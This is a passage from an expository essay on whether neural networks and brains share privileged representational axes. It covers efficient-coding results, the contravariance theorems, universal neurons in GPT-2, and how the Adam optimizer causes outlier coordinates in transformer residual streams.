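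The correction also proves that no other non-negative code with output weights of that size uses less energy. However, the calculation gives 2/3 whatever the angle of rotation, so pairs of units for the original factors would use just as little energy, and minimizing energy doesn't favor any axes in this example. This is a serious gap in the theory's explanation of ReLU networks, because ReLU units can easily form such pairs. The simulations suggest that ReLU networks often specialize anyway, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

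Pairs aren't always worthwhile. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, calculated when the best code for a single variable I uses them. For a variable that is never negative, a single kind of unit is best if

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages. If I is 1 in a tenth of pictures and 0 in the rest, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.1, so pairs would waste energy. Many visual categories are absent from most pictures, so the counterexample may matter less for them than for variables like brightness.

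Non-negativity can fix the axes even when all choices of axes use the same energy, provided the responses spread far enough towards the edges of the allowed region. The same paper states this condition precisely and proves that if two non-negative networks meet it and have the same dot products between stimuli, they must have the same units. Two neurons that each fire at a different place along a track can meet this condition if their firing fields are well separated, but not if the fields overlap too much.

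This result concerns networks that already have the same geometry. Other theorems address whether a difficult task forces networks to share axes.

### Starting weights and the order of learning

A network may not find the best axes even if they exist. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, showed that the axes a network learns can depend heavily on the size of its starting weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs to classify a blob by its horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. An extra input indicated the current task.

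Networks that started with large weights learned mostly by adjusting their output weights, while the hidden units' input weights changed little. This is called lazy learning. Small starting weights led to rich learning, in which the input weights changed substantially and up to about 60% of hidden units became active in only one task. The task signal pushed these units' inputs above zero in one task and below zero in the other, where the ReLU set their output to zero.

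Removing the specialized units reduced accuracy to about 70%, but removing the units that responded in both tasks had no effect. After lazy learning, it made little difference which group the researchers removed. Lazy learning was up to ten times faster, but rich learning was less affected by noisy inputs. Penalizing large weights during training produced the rich solution even when the starting weights were large.

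Flesch and colleagues also reanalyzed recordings from the frontal cortex of two monkeys doing a similar pair of tasks. In one monkey, about 65% of the responsive neurons were selective for the relevant feature in one of the tasks. The other monkey's neurons mostly represented a single feature in both tasks, so the evidence from brains is mixed.

These results show alignment with the tasks and don't directly test whether networks share axes, but they suggest why sharing could vary. Units that keep most of their random starting weights will be tuned differently in every network, while units reshaped by the task may become alike. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* similarly found that how recurrent networks represent relevant and irrelevant stimuli depends on the strength of the noise and the penalty on activity.

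Chen and Bonner (2026) argue in *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* that training favors principal components over single units. In ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the highest-variance components were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some lower-variance ones kept changing until the last epochs. Single units showed no such order. This is evidence that variance determines the order of learning, but not that the final units are arbitrary, because a unit that combines strong and weak components would develop throughout training even if the same unit appeared in every network.

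### Are the axes special because of what matters to people?

The brain's most recognizable axes are for faces, places, bodies, words and food. An obvious explanation is that these things matter to people, so evolution or experience has given them dedicated neurons.

Srivastava and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that artificial networks have units selective for such categories even though they do not need to eat or recognize relatives. Khosla and Wehbe likewise find it striking that brain-like representations emerge in networks trained with only a few computational principles. This kind of selectivity therefore does not require biological needs. Those needs could still contribute to it in brains, since two systems can develop similar units for different reasons.

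Human interests can also influence a network through its training data. People tend to photograph what matters to them, and people chose the categories in ImageNet. A network trained on these photographs has no needs of its own, but the statistics of the images and the distinctions it has to make partly reflect human needs.

The two explanations may also account for different things. Limits on activity and wiring could explain why a category gets its own units instead of being spread across all of them, but they don't determine which categories a system needs to distinguish. In Whittington and colleagues' theory, a factor needs its own units only if a later stage reads it out. Biological importance could determine what later stages read out in a brain, as the training objective does in an artificial network. To help separate the effects of the images from those of the task, researchers could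 train the same network on photo collections that differ only in how often food appears, with and without food labels.

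## Does a hard task force networks onto the same axes?

Limits on activity and wiring are one possible reason for shared axes, and the difficulty of the task is another. In 2021, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the less its solutions can differ. For example, far fewer kinds of network can sort photographs into 1,000 categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background. Two networks that can sort the photographs should therefore have more in common with each other, and with a brain that can do it too.

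Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions, but its solutions may vary just as much. Similarly, the heights of people born on a Tuesday vary as much as everyone else's. The principle therefore needs an argument about which differences a hard task removes. Yamins and Aran Nayebi offer one in *Contravariance Theory*, as two theorems.

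### Weak and strong alignment

In the networks they consider, each unit computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and then applies a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. Let z(x) be the list of pre-activations in one layer of network A for input x, and u(x) the list in the corresponding layer of network B.

The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if

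u(x) = T z(x) + a

for every input, where a is a fixed list of numbers and T is a matrix that loses no information. T can be a rotation, so weak alignment is no evidence of shared axes. The networks are strongly aligned if every unit j in A also has its own partner i in B, with

u_i(x) = α z_j(x)

For ReLUs, α can be any number except zero. For softplus units, it has to be 1.

The axis of a ReLU unit is used if the unit's nonlinearity affects the task. Some inputs must push the unit's pre-activation above zero and others below it, and the next layer must give its output a nonzero weight. A unit that is always active behaves like a linear unit, and a unit whose output gets zero weight could be deleted. The used-axis budget, m(ε), is the smallest number of used axes that a network of a given design needs in the layer to reduce its error to ε. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by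 this budget.

### Why a rotation disrupts the next layer

According to the weak-strong theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every used axis in the earlier layer has a partner in the other network.

An example with two ReLU units shows why. Suppose network A's pre-activations are z₁ and z₂, and network B's are the same values rotated by 45 degrees, so that u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The table shows the values for three inputs before and after the ReLUs.

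| Input | A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.71, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Last | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 1.41) | (0.71, 1.41) |

After the ReLU, A's middle response is exactly halfway between the other two. A linear map preserves halfway points, even if it also adds a constant. If such a map turned A's outputs into B's, the middle response of B's first unit would be 0.35, but it is 0. The next layer can't remove this difference, because it computes weighted sums. A's middle response stays halfway between the other two, and B's doesn't unless the next layer gives B's first unit a weight of zero, which means it doesn't use that unit's axis.

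A ReLU's output has a kink, or sudden change of slope, wherever its pre-activation is zero. A's kinks fall on the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while B's fall on z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂. A linear map that loses no information cannot create or remove kinks, so weak alignment at the next layer requires both networks to have their kinks on the same lines. If two linear functions are zero on the same line, one is a multiple of the other, which is what strong alignment means. The argument also works with more units, where the lines become planes. Softplus has no kinks, so the proof for softplus units uses the curvature of their outputs.

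If network A solves the task to within error ε and its layer has d units, the theorem gives the bound

aligned share of A's axes ≥ m(ε)/d

If the task requires 400 used axes, at least 78% of the axes in a layer of 512 units have partners. In a layer of 1,024 units, the guaranteed minimum is 39%. The true share could be higher, because the theorem also covers used axes that the task doesn't require.

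Difficulty affects only this count. An easy task that needs two used axes in a two-unit layer gives a guarantee of 100%. Yamins and Nayebi summarize the theorem as "hard tasks cause privileged axes", but the theorem assumes weak alignment and doesn't show that a hard task produces it.

Strong alignment also doesn't guarantee a high matching score. Identical axes count only once in the theorem, so the bar network and its version with 100 copies of one unit are perfectly aligned, although their soft matching score is 0.51. And because α can be negative for ReLUs, one unit can be active exactly when its partner is silent. For example, suppose three units have pre-activations that always add up to zero, and the next layer adds up their outputs. Reversing the sign of all three pre-activations leaves the total unchanged, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The original and reversed networks are strongly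 aligned, but if the pre-activations are normally distributed with equal variance, the best one-to-one match between the units' outputs has an average correlation of only 0.43. This case is rare, because randomly chosen weights would almost never cancel so exactly.

### Working back from the output

The weak-strong theorem leaves open why two networks would be weakly aligned in the first place. The zippering theorem addresses this by starting from agreement at the last layer and working backwards. If φ is the nonlinearity and g_j(x) is the pre-activation of unit j, each unit in the next layer computes

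b + Σ v_j φ(g_j(x))

for some constant b and weights v_j. Suppose both networks compute the same functions in that next layer, up to a linear map. Two sums with different ingredients could in principle give the same function. Yamins and Nayebi prove that this almost never happens if both layers are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates or cancels what the others contribute. Both networks must then have the same pre-activations, apart from their order and scale. The layer is therefore strongly aligned, and the argument starts again one layer further back.

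The main obstacle is that some layers can pass values through unchanged, since a pair of ReLUs can reproduce z as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). Two networks could therefore carry out the same steps at different depths and match only at the output. Minimality rules out most such arrangements, and the rest require exact relationships among the weights. Those remaining cases take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so a network with randomly drawn weights has zero probability of being one of them.

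The theorem is named after a saw-tooth pattern in prediction scores across the layers of the AlexNet copies that Thobani and colleagues used as simulated animals. Linear regression predicted one copy's activity from another's accurately before each nonlinearity and less accurately after it, but accuracy recovered at the next layer's pre-activations.

Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drops as a sign that the nonlinearities are used. They argue that the next layer's weights then make the networks similar again by suppressing what is specific to each copy. But the drops are hard to reconcile with strong alignment. If every softplus unit had a partner with the same pre-activation, the partners would also have the same output, and regression would work as well after the nonlinearity as before it.

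The formula that inverts the softplus before fitting a linear map predicted the same outputs considerably better than regression did, so the networks' built-in noise doesn't explain the drops. If the fitted map had only renumbered the units, ordinary regression could have done just as well, so units in the middle layers of one copy seem to correspond to mixtures of units in another. This shows that networks can be close to weak alignment in every layer and still be far from strong alignment. It doesn't refute the theorems, because the match before the nonlinearity wasn't perfect.

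### How much mismatch can the theorems tolerate?

Both theorems have soft versions for networks that are only approximately aligned. In the soft weak-strong theorem, the share of A's axes that have a partner of at least quality θ (where 1 is a perfect match) is no lower than

m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ measure how far the networks are from weak alignment in the two layers, W contains B's weights between those layers, and κ is a positive constant that depends on θ and on the set of networks being considered. With 400 required axes and 512 units, the guarantee is still 59% if the sum in brackets is 10 times κ, but it is zero at 20 times κ. The proof shows that κ exists but doesn't give its value, which Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work.

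The corresponding bound for the zippering theorem is

1 − e²L² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer. L is a product with one factor for each layer the argument goes back through, and each factor limits how much larger the mismatch can be one layer earlier. Suppose every factor is 2, the layers have 512 units, and θ is 0.9. To guarantee partners for half of the axes one layer back, the mismatch at the end can be as large as 0.8. To guarantee the same five layers back, it can be no larger than 0.05.

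The factors may well be larger than 2. A layer that almost erases some directions has a large factor, because a big difference in the layer before it can become a small difference in its output. Yamins and Nayebi explain the saw-tooth by proposing that the weights suppress some directions in this way. The last layers of real networks may not agree very closely either, since two classifiers that each label 60% of photographs correctly can make different mistakes.

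It is also unclear whether trained networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi point out that a network can have many more weights than it needs and still use most of its axes. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in practice, partly because models keep improving as they get larger. But this improvement only shows that some of the extra units help, not that the task requires most of them. Measuring m/d would involve removing units, or retraining networks with narrower layers, as they recommend.

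The argument from randomly drawn weights has a similar weakness, because training doesn't draw weights at random. The weights that solve a task exactly also usually take up zero volume, yet training moves towards them. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to favor the exceptional cases, but they acknowledge that the question is open.

Researchers find partial matches between the units of different networks, and the share of units with a good match varies greatly between the layers of an image classifier. Yamins and Nayebi regard above-chance matching scores as consistent with their theorems. They are, but this is a weak test, because the amount of matching that the theorems guarantee could be zero for these networks.

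A better test is whether harder tasks produce closer matches, and the evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues, rotation generally reduced the match between networks more when they were trained on ImageNet than when they were trained on CIFAR-100, an easier task. But the matching scores before rotation were about the same for the two tasks.

### Same function, different representation

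Another way to test contravariance is to ask how much two networks can differ while computing exactly the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) answered this for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. If the hidden layer is wide enough, its responses can have almost any geometry while the network computes the same function. To demonstrate this, they chose weights that arranged the hidden responses to a set of items in the shape of an elephant.

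If a linear network must also minimize the summed squares of its hidden responses and output weights, only one geometry remains. But every rotation of the hidden layer is an equally good solution, so this kind of efficiency can determine the network's geometry without determining its axes.

Braun and colleagues also found that pressure to be robust to noise in the weights is enough to lead a network to this geometry, while pressure to perform well on new data or to be robust to noisy inputs is not. Brains plausibly face this pressure because their synapses are noisy, but in a linear network it still leaves the axes free to rotate.

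They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden responses to 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing how the network classified any training image. Recognizing digits is a fairly easy task, so this doesn't show that a hard task would leave as much freedom to change the hidden responses. But some of their other methods work for any task, such as adding hidden units with output weights of zero, or duplicating units and halving the output weights of both copies.

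Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, proved that a broad class of changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer affects that layer in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or rescaling response patterns. They then used RSA to score networks that compute the same function on their similarity to a fixed reference geometry. In ReLU networks, the range of possible scores grows with the width of the hidden layer up to a limit that is the same for every function.

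If the inputs have at least about as many dimensions as there are stimuli, as photographs often do, the scores can usually come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference. A network is wide enough for this if it has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the function needs, where P is the number of stimuli. This means 189 extra units for 20 stimuli and 499,499 for 1,000. Imitating one particular network can take far fewer, because a researcher can add copies of that network's hidden units, give them output weights that cancel or are zero, and scale up their responses until they dominate the geometry.

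Theiss and colleagues conclude that contravariance need not hold for networks with more units than their task requires, unless something else constrains them. A network can have extra units that don't affect its output, however hard its task is. If networks grow with the difficulty of their tasks, as they tend to in practice, the variety of possible solutions may not shrink.

This conclusion is compatible with the weak-strong theorem, and part of the analysis supports the theorem. However Theiss and colleagues' changes alter a ReLU network, it must keep at least one unit for each kink that the function requires, although that unit's sign may be reversed. The necessary axes therefore remain, but they can become a small minority. If a function needs 10 units and the network has 1,000, up to 99% of the units could be unnecessary, so a high average match between two such networks would not be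 guaranteed. The disagreement between the two papers is about whether trained networks and brains are close to minimal.

A penalty on large weights makes a network more like a minimal one. A unit with no effect on the output still has incoming weights, so removing it lowers the penalty. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all networks that compute a given function with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same geometry, whatever their width. In that geometry, each response pattern counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. One condition excludes cases like the three units with reversed signs, where both versions of the network have equally large weights and so incur the same penalty.

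### What happens when recurrent networks learn harder tasks?

Training may not produce every solution that these proofs show is possible. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) investigated which solutions it does produce. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, on four tasks. In one task, the network had to remember the last signal on each of several channels, and adding channels made the task harder.

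On harder tasks, the networks' dynamics (how their activity evolved over time) became more alike, but their weights became less alike. The measure of dynamics ignores rotation, so this similarity isn't evidence of shared axes. The measure of weights depends on the axes because it allows only renumbering of the units.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the weights differ because of renumbering, rescaling and redundant or unused units. However, Huang and colleagues had already corrected for renumbering, and rescaling their tanh units would have changed what the networks compute. Redundant units could still explain the difference. So could reversed signs, since reversing a tanh unit's sign leaves the network's function unchanged if its weights change to match. The networks' weights also moved further from their starting values on harder tasks, which could increase the distance between networks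 even if their units were no less similar. The result is therefore only weak evidence against shared axes. SVCCA, which compares static representations, didn't show the same pattern as the comparison of dynamics.

When Huang and colleagues kept the strength of feature learning constant, wider networks had more similar dynamics, weights and behavior. A wider network can compute the same function in more ways, so training evidently doesn't arrive at one of them at random. Penalties that encouraged simpler weights, either sparse or low-rank, also made the networks more alike.

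*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that ordinary training can produce qualitatively different solutions even when the training settings are identical. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents a way to search for more of them, by penalizing a network during training if its activity can be linearly predicted from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks solved standard neuroscience tasks with different geometries and dynamics, and some did better than usual under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. These tasks therefore don't force networks into weak alignment. Contravariance predicts that such alternatives become harder to find as tasks get harder, which the same method could test.

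### Does the choice of measure still matter?

Yamins and Nayebi argue from their theorems that if solving the same hard task leads to weak alignment, and weak alignment leads to strong alignment, then loose and strict measures should lead to the same conclusion. They suggest that the search for the right measure is therefore "a bit moot".

They make an exception for RSA and CKA, because duplicated and rescaled units can change those scores even when the axes match. They propose correcting for this before comparing networks. But researchers mostly use the uncorrected versions, so the choice between RSA and regression still affects their conclusions.

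The theorems show that regression and unit matching agree when alignment is perfect. But researchers have to compare imperfect models, and measures that agree about a perfect match can still rank imperfect ones differently. In Thobani and colleagues' networks, similarity between copies of the same layer was high by the softplus formula and low by soft matching. Braun and colleagues found that, in their linear networks, regression scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function.

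The theorems are a better argument for using both regression and unit matching. If two networks predict each other well by regression in successive layers but their units match poorly, either some units are redundant or unused, or the remaining mismatch is too large for the guarantee to apply. Researchers could test the first explanation by removing unnecessary units and repeating both comparisons. If the units then matched much better, redundancy would have been hiding shared axes. If they still matched poorly while regression remained accurate, the theorems would probably not explain whatever axes the networks share.

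## Where are the privileged axes in transformers?

The theorems about hard tasks depend on a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. Much of the activity researchers record from transformers comes from a part of the network without such a nonlinearity, so whether they find shared axes may depend on which part they record from.

### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model and patches of an image in a vision transformer. The residual stream holds a list of numbers for each token, and every block of the network adds to it twice:

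y = x + A(LN(x))

x′ = y + M(LN(y))

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the block, A is the attention sublayer and M is the MLP. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a token's numbers, rescales them to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.

Each unit in the MLP's hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the input and applies a nonlinearity to that sum. In ViT-B, a common vision transformer, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and the hidden layer has 3,072 units. The attention sublayer has several heads, each of which calculates how much weight a token should give to other tokens (the head's attention pattern) and adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the residual stream.

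The attention and MLP sublayers both read the residual stream through weight matrices and write to it through others. Apart from a small effect of layer normalization, rotating the stream therefore changes nothing if the writing matrices apply the rotation and the reading matrices undo it. This does not work in the MLP's hidden layer because of the nonlinearity. Attention heads are an intermediate case, because the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary but its attention pattern and output are not. A head calculates its attention pattern from a product QKᵀ, where Q and K are two sets of weighted sums of the input. Replacing Q with QR and K with K(R⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible R, leaves the product unchanged.

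### A negative result in vision transformers

In their 2025 study, Kapoor and colleagues trained copies of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. They compared the copies layer by layer using the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the image patches. As in convolutional networks, Procrustes alignment did nearly as well as linear regression. But a random rotation made no statistically detectable difference to the one-to-one matching scores.

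Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the type of nonlinearity may be responsible. Their convolutional networks used ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative, while vision transformers use GeLU, a smooth function whose output can fall to about −0.17. However, GeLU acts in the MLP's hidden layer, while the class token is part of the residual stream, which would have no unit-by-unit nonlinearity even if the MLPs used ReLUs. They also mention that the penultimate layer of a vision transformer often lacks any nonlinearity, which is closer to the likely explanation.

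Yamins and Nayebi develop that explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider an idealized transformer in which any invertible matrix can mix the residual stream's coordinates, with the weights adjusted to compensate. The new network computes the same function, and its residual stream is an exact linear transformation of the original. But for almost every matrix, no coordinate in one stream matches any coordinate in the other.

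They prove that if two transformers' residual streams match up to a linear map, every MLP unit that the task requires in one has a counterpart in the other. The same is true of every required head, provided heads are compared by their attention patterns and outputs. The proof works backwards from the output, subtracting the contributions of the matched units and heads to recover the residual stream before each sublayer. Layer normalization can prevent this by hiding differences between two inputs, but only if the weights cancel exactly.

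According to this theory, the vision transformer result comes from testing the residual stream, the one place where there is no reason to expect shared axes. This reading is reasonable, but the result doesn't support the theory, because the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts it too. The informative test would be to rotate the MLP units and the residual stream of the same pair of transformers and see whether only the MLP units match less well. Yamins and Nayebi don't report this experiment, and nobody appears to have run it or the corresponding test on heads. Their theorems also cover only ReLU and softplus, although they expect the results to extend to GeLU. For heads, they must also assume that several heads in one network don't jointly compute what a single head computes in the other.

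### Neurons that recur in language models

The closest test of the prediction for MLP units predates the theory. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 language models trained from different random starting weights. They recorded the activity of each hidden MLP unit, which they called a neuron, over 100 million tokens of text.

For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in a second copy, then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of the second copy's neurons. They averaged this excess over the other four copies and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. Studies of image classifiers lack a similar count that compares every unit with its own rotated baseline.

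In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another language model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Some of the other neurons may still match better than chance. For example, a neuron with a best match of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would miss the threshold, even though its match is clearly better than a random direction's.

Still, the shares are low, given that the theory predicts a partner for every required unit. The models may be too far from an exact linear match for the theorem's guarantee to apply, or the task may require only a small part of each hidden layer. GPT-2 uses GeLU, so the result shows that GeLU doesn't prevent units from matching.

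The universal neurons are unusual in other ways. They tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong responses, while the activity of other neurons is close to Gaussian. Many have a recognizable function:

- Some respond to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there is a universal neuron that responds most to that letter and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.
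- Some respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, and others to a token's position in the text.
- Some respond to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that some neurons raise the probability of a group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the middle of the network, but those that lower them outnumber them near the end. One neuron in the last layer barely affects which token is most likely but makes the model's prediction less certain, by increasing the factor that layer normalization divides by. Other neurons effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the start of the text, from which it gets almost no information.

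Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% three quarters of the way through. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends more on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal than on the stage of training. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

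They also report that silencing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than silencing all the others. If the others really made up about 95% of the MLP neurons, it's very surprising that removing them had little effect. I would want to see this replicated before concluding that the universal neurons account for most of the MLP neurons' effect on the model's predictions.

It isn't clear whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility because GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of them than GPT-2 small. But Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small, also has a smaller share than GPT-2 small. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues add that the rotated baseline may rise with model size, which would reduce the excess correlation even if the neurons matched equally well. They suggest using the same baseline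 for every size.

Evidence from larger models would help, but neither study matched neurons in a model with more than a few hundred million parameters. Doing so requires training several large models that differ only in their random starting points, which is expensive. Gurnee and colleagues found the same progression from promoting to suppressing tokens in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. This shows that certain roles recur at larger scales, but not that individual neurons match across models.

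### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. No coordinate should stand out like this if the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the model's 1,280 residual coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in about 131,000 tokens.

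Because that threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far from the rest. For a token with coordinates v₁ to v_d, it is

kurtosis = mean((vᵢ − v̄)⁴) / (mean((vᵢ − v̄)²))²

where v̄ is the average coordinate. If the model represents features along random directions, the coordinates should follow a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A single coordinate of 20 among 1,279 others with a variance of 1 would raise it to about 74. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

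This is strong evidence that the native coordinates are special within that model. Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

- Layer normalization depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model's weights hardly affected its performance.
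- To check whether precision mattered during training, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the sublayers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3.

When every sublayer in a rotated model used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates in which the sublayers did their calculations. When each sublayer had its own rotation, there were hardly any outliers anywhere. The outliers therefore seem to depend on many sublayers sharing the same coordinates, but the model can perform well without them.

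### The role of the optimizer

That left Adam, the standard algorithm for training transformers, as the most likely cause. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to m/√v. This makes its steps depend on the axes. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step proportional to (1, 0). If the same gradient is rotated by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the step is proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient, so rotating the gradient only rotates the step.

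In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Adam reached the same loss in about one sixteenth as many steps. The comparison used only one small model, but the difference is very large and has independent support. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which calculates Adam's averages in a rotated set of coordinates, and found that this effectively eliminated the outliers.

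Outliers also make it harder to store a model's activity in fewer bits. *S2D* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the extreme values are mostly preventable artifacts of training, but that the directions in which they occur carry meaningful information.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) contrasts Adam, which adjusts each weight separately, with Shampoo and SOAP, which rescale combinations of weights. Muon, the optimizer used to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, also works on whole matrices. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), it multiplies the averaged gradient matrix M by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2). If a rotation R turns M into RM, the step is also rotated by R, so Muon doesn't treat the native axes differently from any others. However, developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and embeddings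 write directly to the residual stream.

There is little direct evidence on whether Muon reduces outliers. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than models fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, but the differences were small. This is a weak test because pretraining had already shaped the models before fine-tuning. Training the same model from scratch with each optimizer would be much more informative.

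### Favored axes need not be shared

Adam could cause features to line up with the native axes in every model without giving the axes of different models the same tuning. It applies the same update rule to every coordinate, so it doesn't favor placing a given feature on any particular one.

Kurtosis also measures something different from tuning. It is calculated across the coordinates of a single token, while a tuning curve shows how one coordinate responds to different stimuli. A coordinate with a value of 20 for every token would greatly increase kurtosis but have no tuning.

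De Varda and colleagues tested whether residual axes are shared by comparing the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each coordinate in one model with its best counterpart in another on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop occurred in every pair of models, including pairs with different designs, but it was only about 8%.

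They found a similar pattern when they matched coordinates to voxels in the brain's language network. Rotating the coordinates reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Even the native coordinates explained less than 1% of a typical voxel's variance, so this is evidence of a slight preference for the native axes, not of a close match between coordinates and voxels.

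These results may not conflict with the negative result in vision transformers, because an effect this small would be easy to miss in a comparison of a few networks. De Varda and colleagues also counted negative correlations as matches, while the one-to-one matching in the vision study did not. This difference matters because Adam treats a coordinate and its negative alike, so two models that share an axis should give it opposite signs about half the time.

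Outliers could also produce a drop, even if the two models shared no axes. Suppose one of 100 residual coordinates has 100 times the variance of each of the others. After a rotation that mixes the coordinates evenly, about half of each new coordinate's variance comes from the outlier. The rotated coordinates would match most of another model's coordinates less well. Rescaling the coordinates to equal variance before rotation would prevent this. De Varda and colleagues did leave out the first token of each sentence, and some final tokens, because extremely large activity on those tokens had inflated the results.

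The preference for native axes appears mostly during training. In pairs of Pythia models of five sizes, the average gap between native and rotated scores rose from 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) to 0.014 at the end. The gap grew most after about 60 billion tokens. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, Procrustes similarity between Pythia models peaked earlier, at around 8 to 10 billion tokens. The two studies used different sentences, but their results suggest that language models first arrive at a similar geometry and only later develop slightly similar axes.

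De Varda and colleagues propose that the residual stream could inherit shared axes from the MLPs. Adam separately adjusts each weight that connects an MLP unit to a residual coordinate. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few MLP units, its tuning will resemble theirs, and if those units recur in other models, the coordinate might too. This would explain how an optimizer with no preference among features could contribute to shared axes, but nobody has tested it. Researchers could check whether the best-matched residual coordinates receive most of their input from universal neurons. They could also repeat the comparison on pairs of models trained with SGD or OrthoAdam, where the gap should shrink or disappear if Adam is necessary.

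## Are single units the right axes to compare?

Only a few percent of the MLP units in GPT-2 have close counterparts in another copy of the model. The copies could still represent the same things, because two networks could share all their features even if none of their units matched. In superposition, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space rather than giving it a unit of its own. These directions overlap, so the network can store more features than it has units.

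### Three features in two units

Suppose two networks each represent vertical, horizontal and diagonal bars with two units, whose activations can be negative. Each picture contains at most one bar.

| Picture | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Horizontal bar | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal bar | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

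A later stage can recover all three features from network A. Positive values of unit 1 indicate a vertical bar, negative values indicate a horizontal bar, and unit 2 indicates a diagonal bar. The features are just as easy to recover from network B, but there the horizontal and diagonal bars share a unit.

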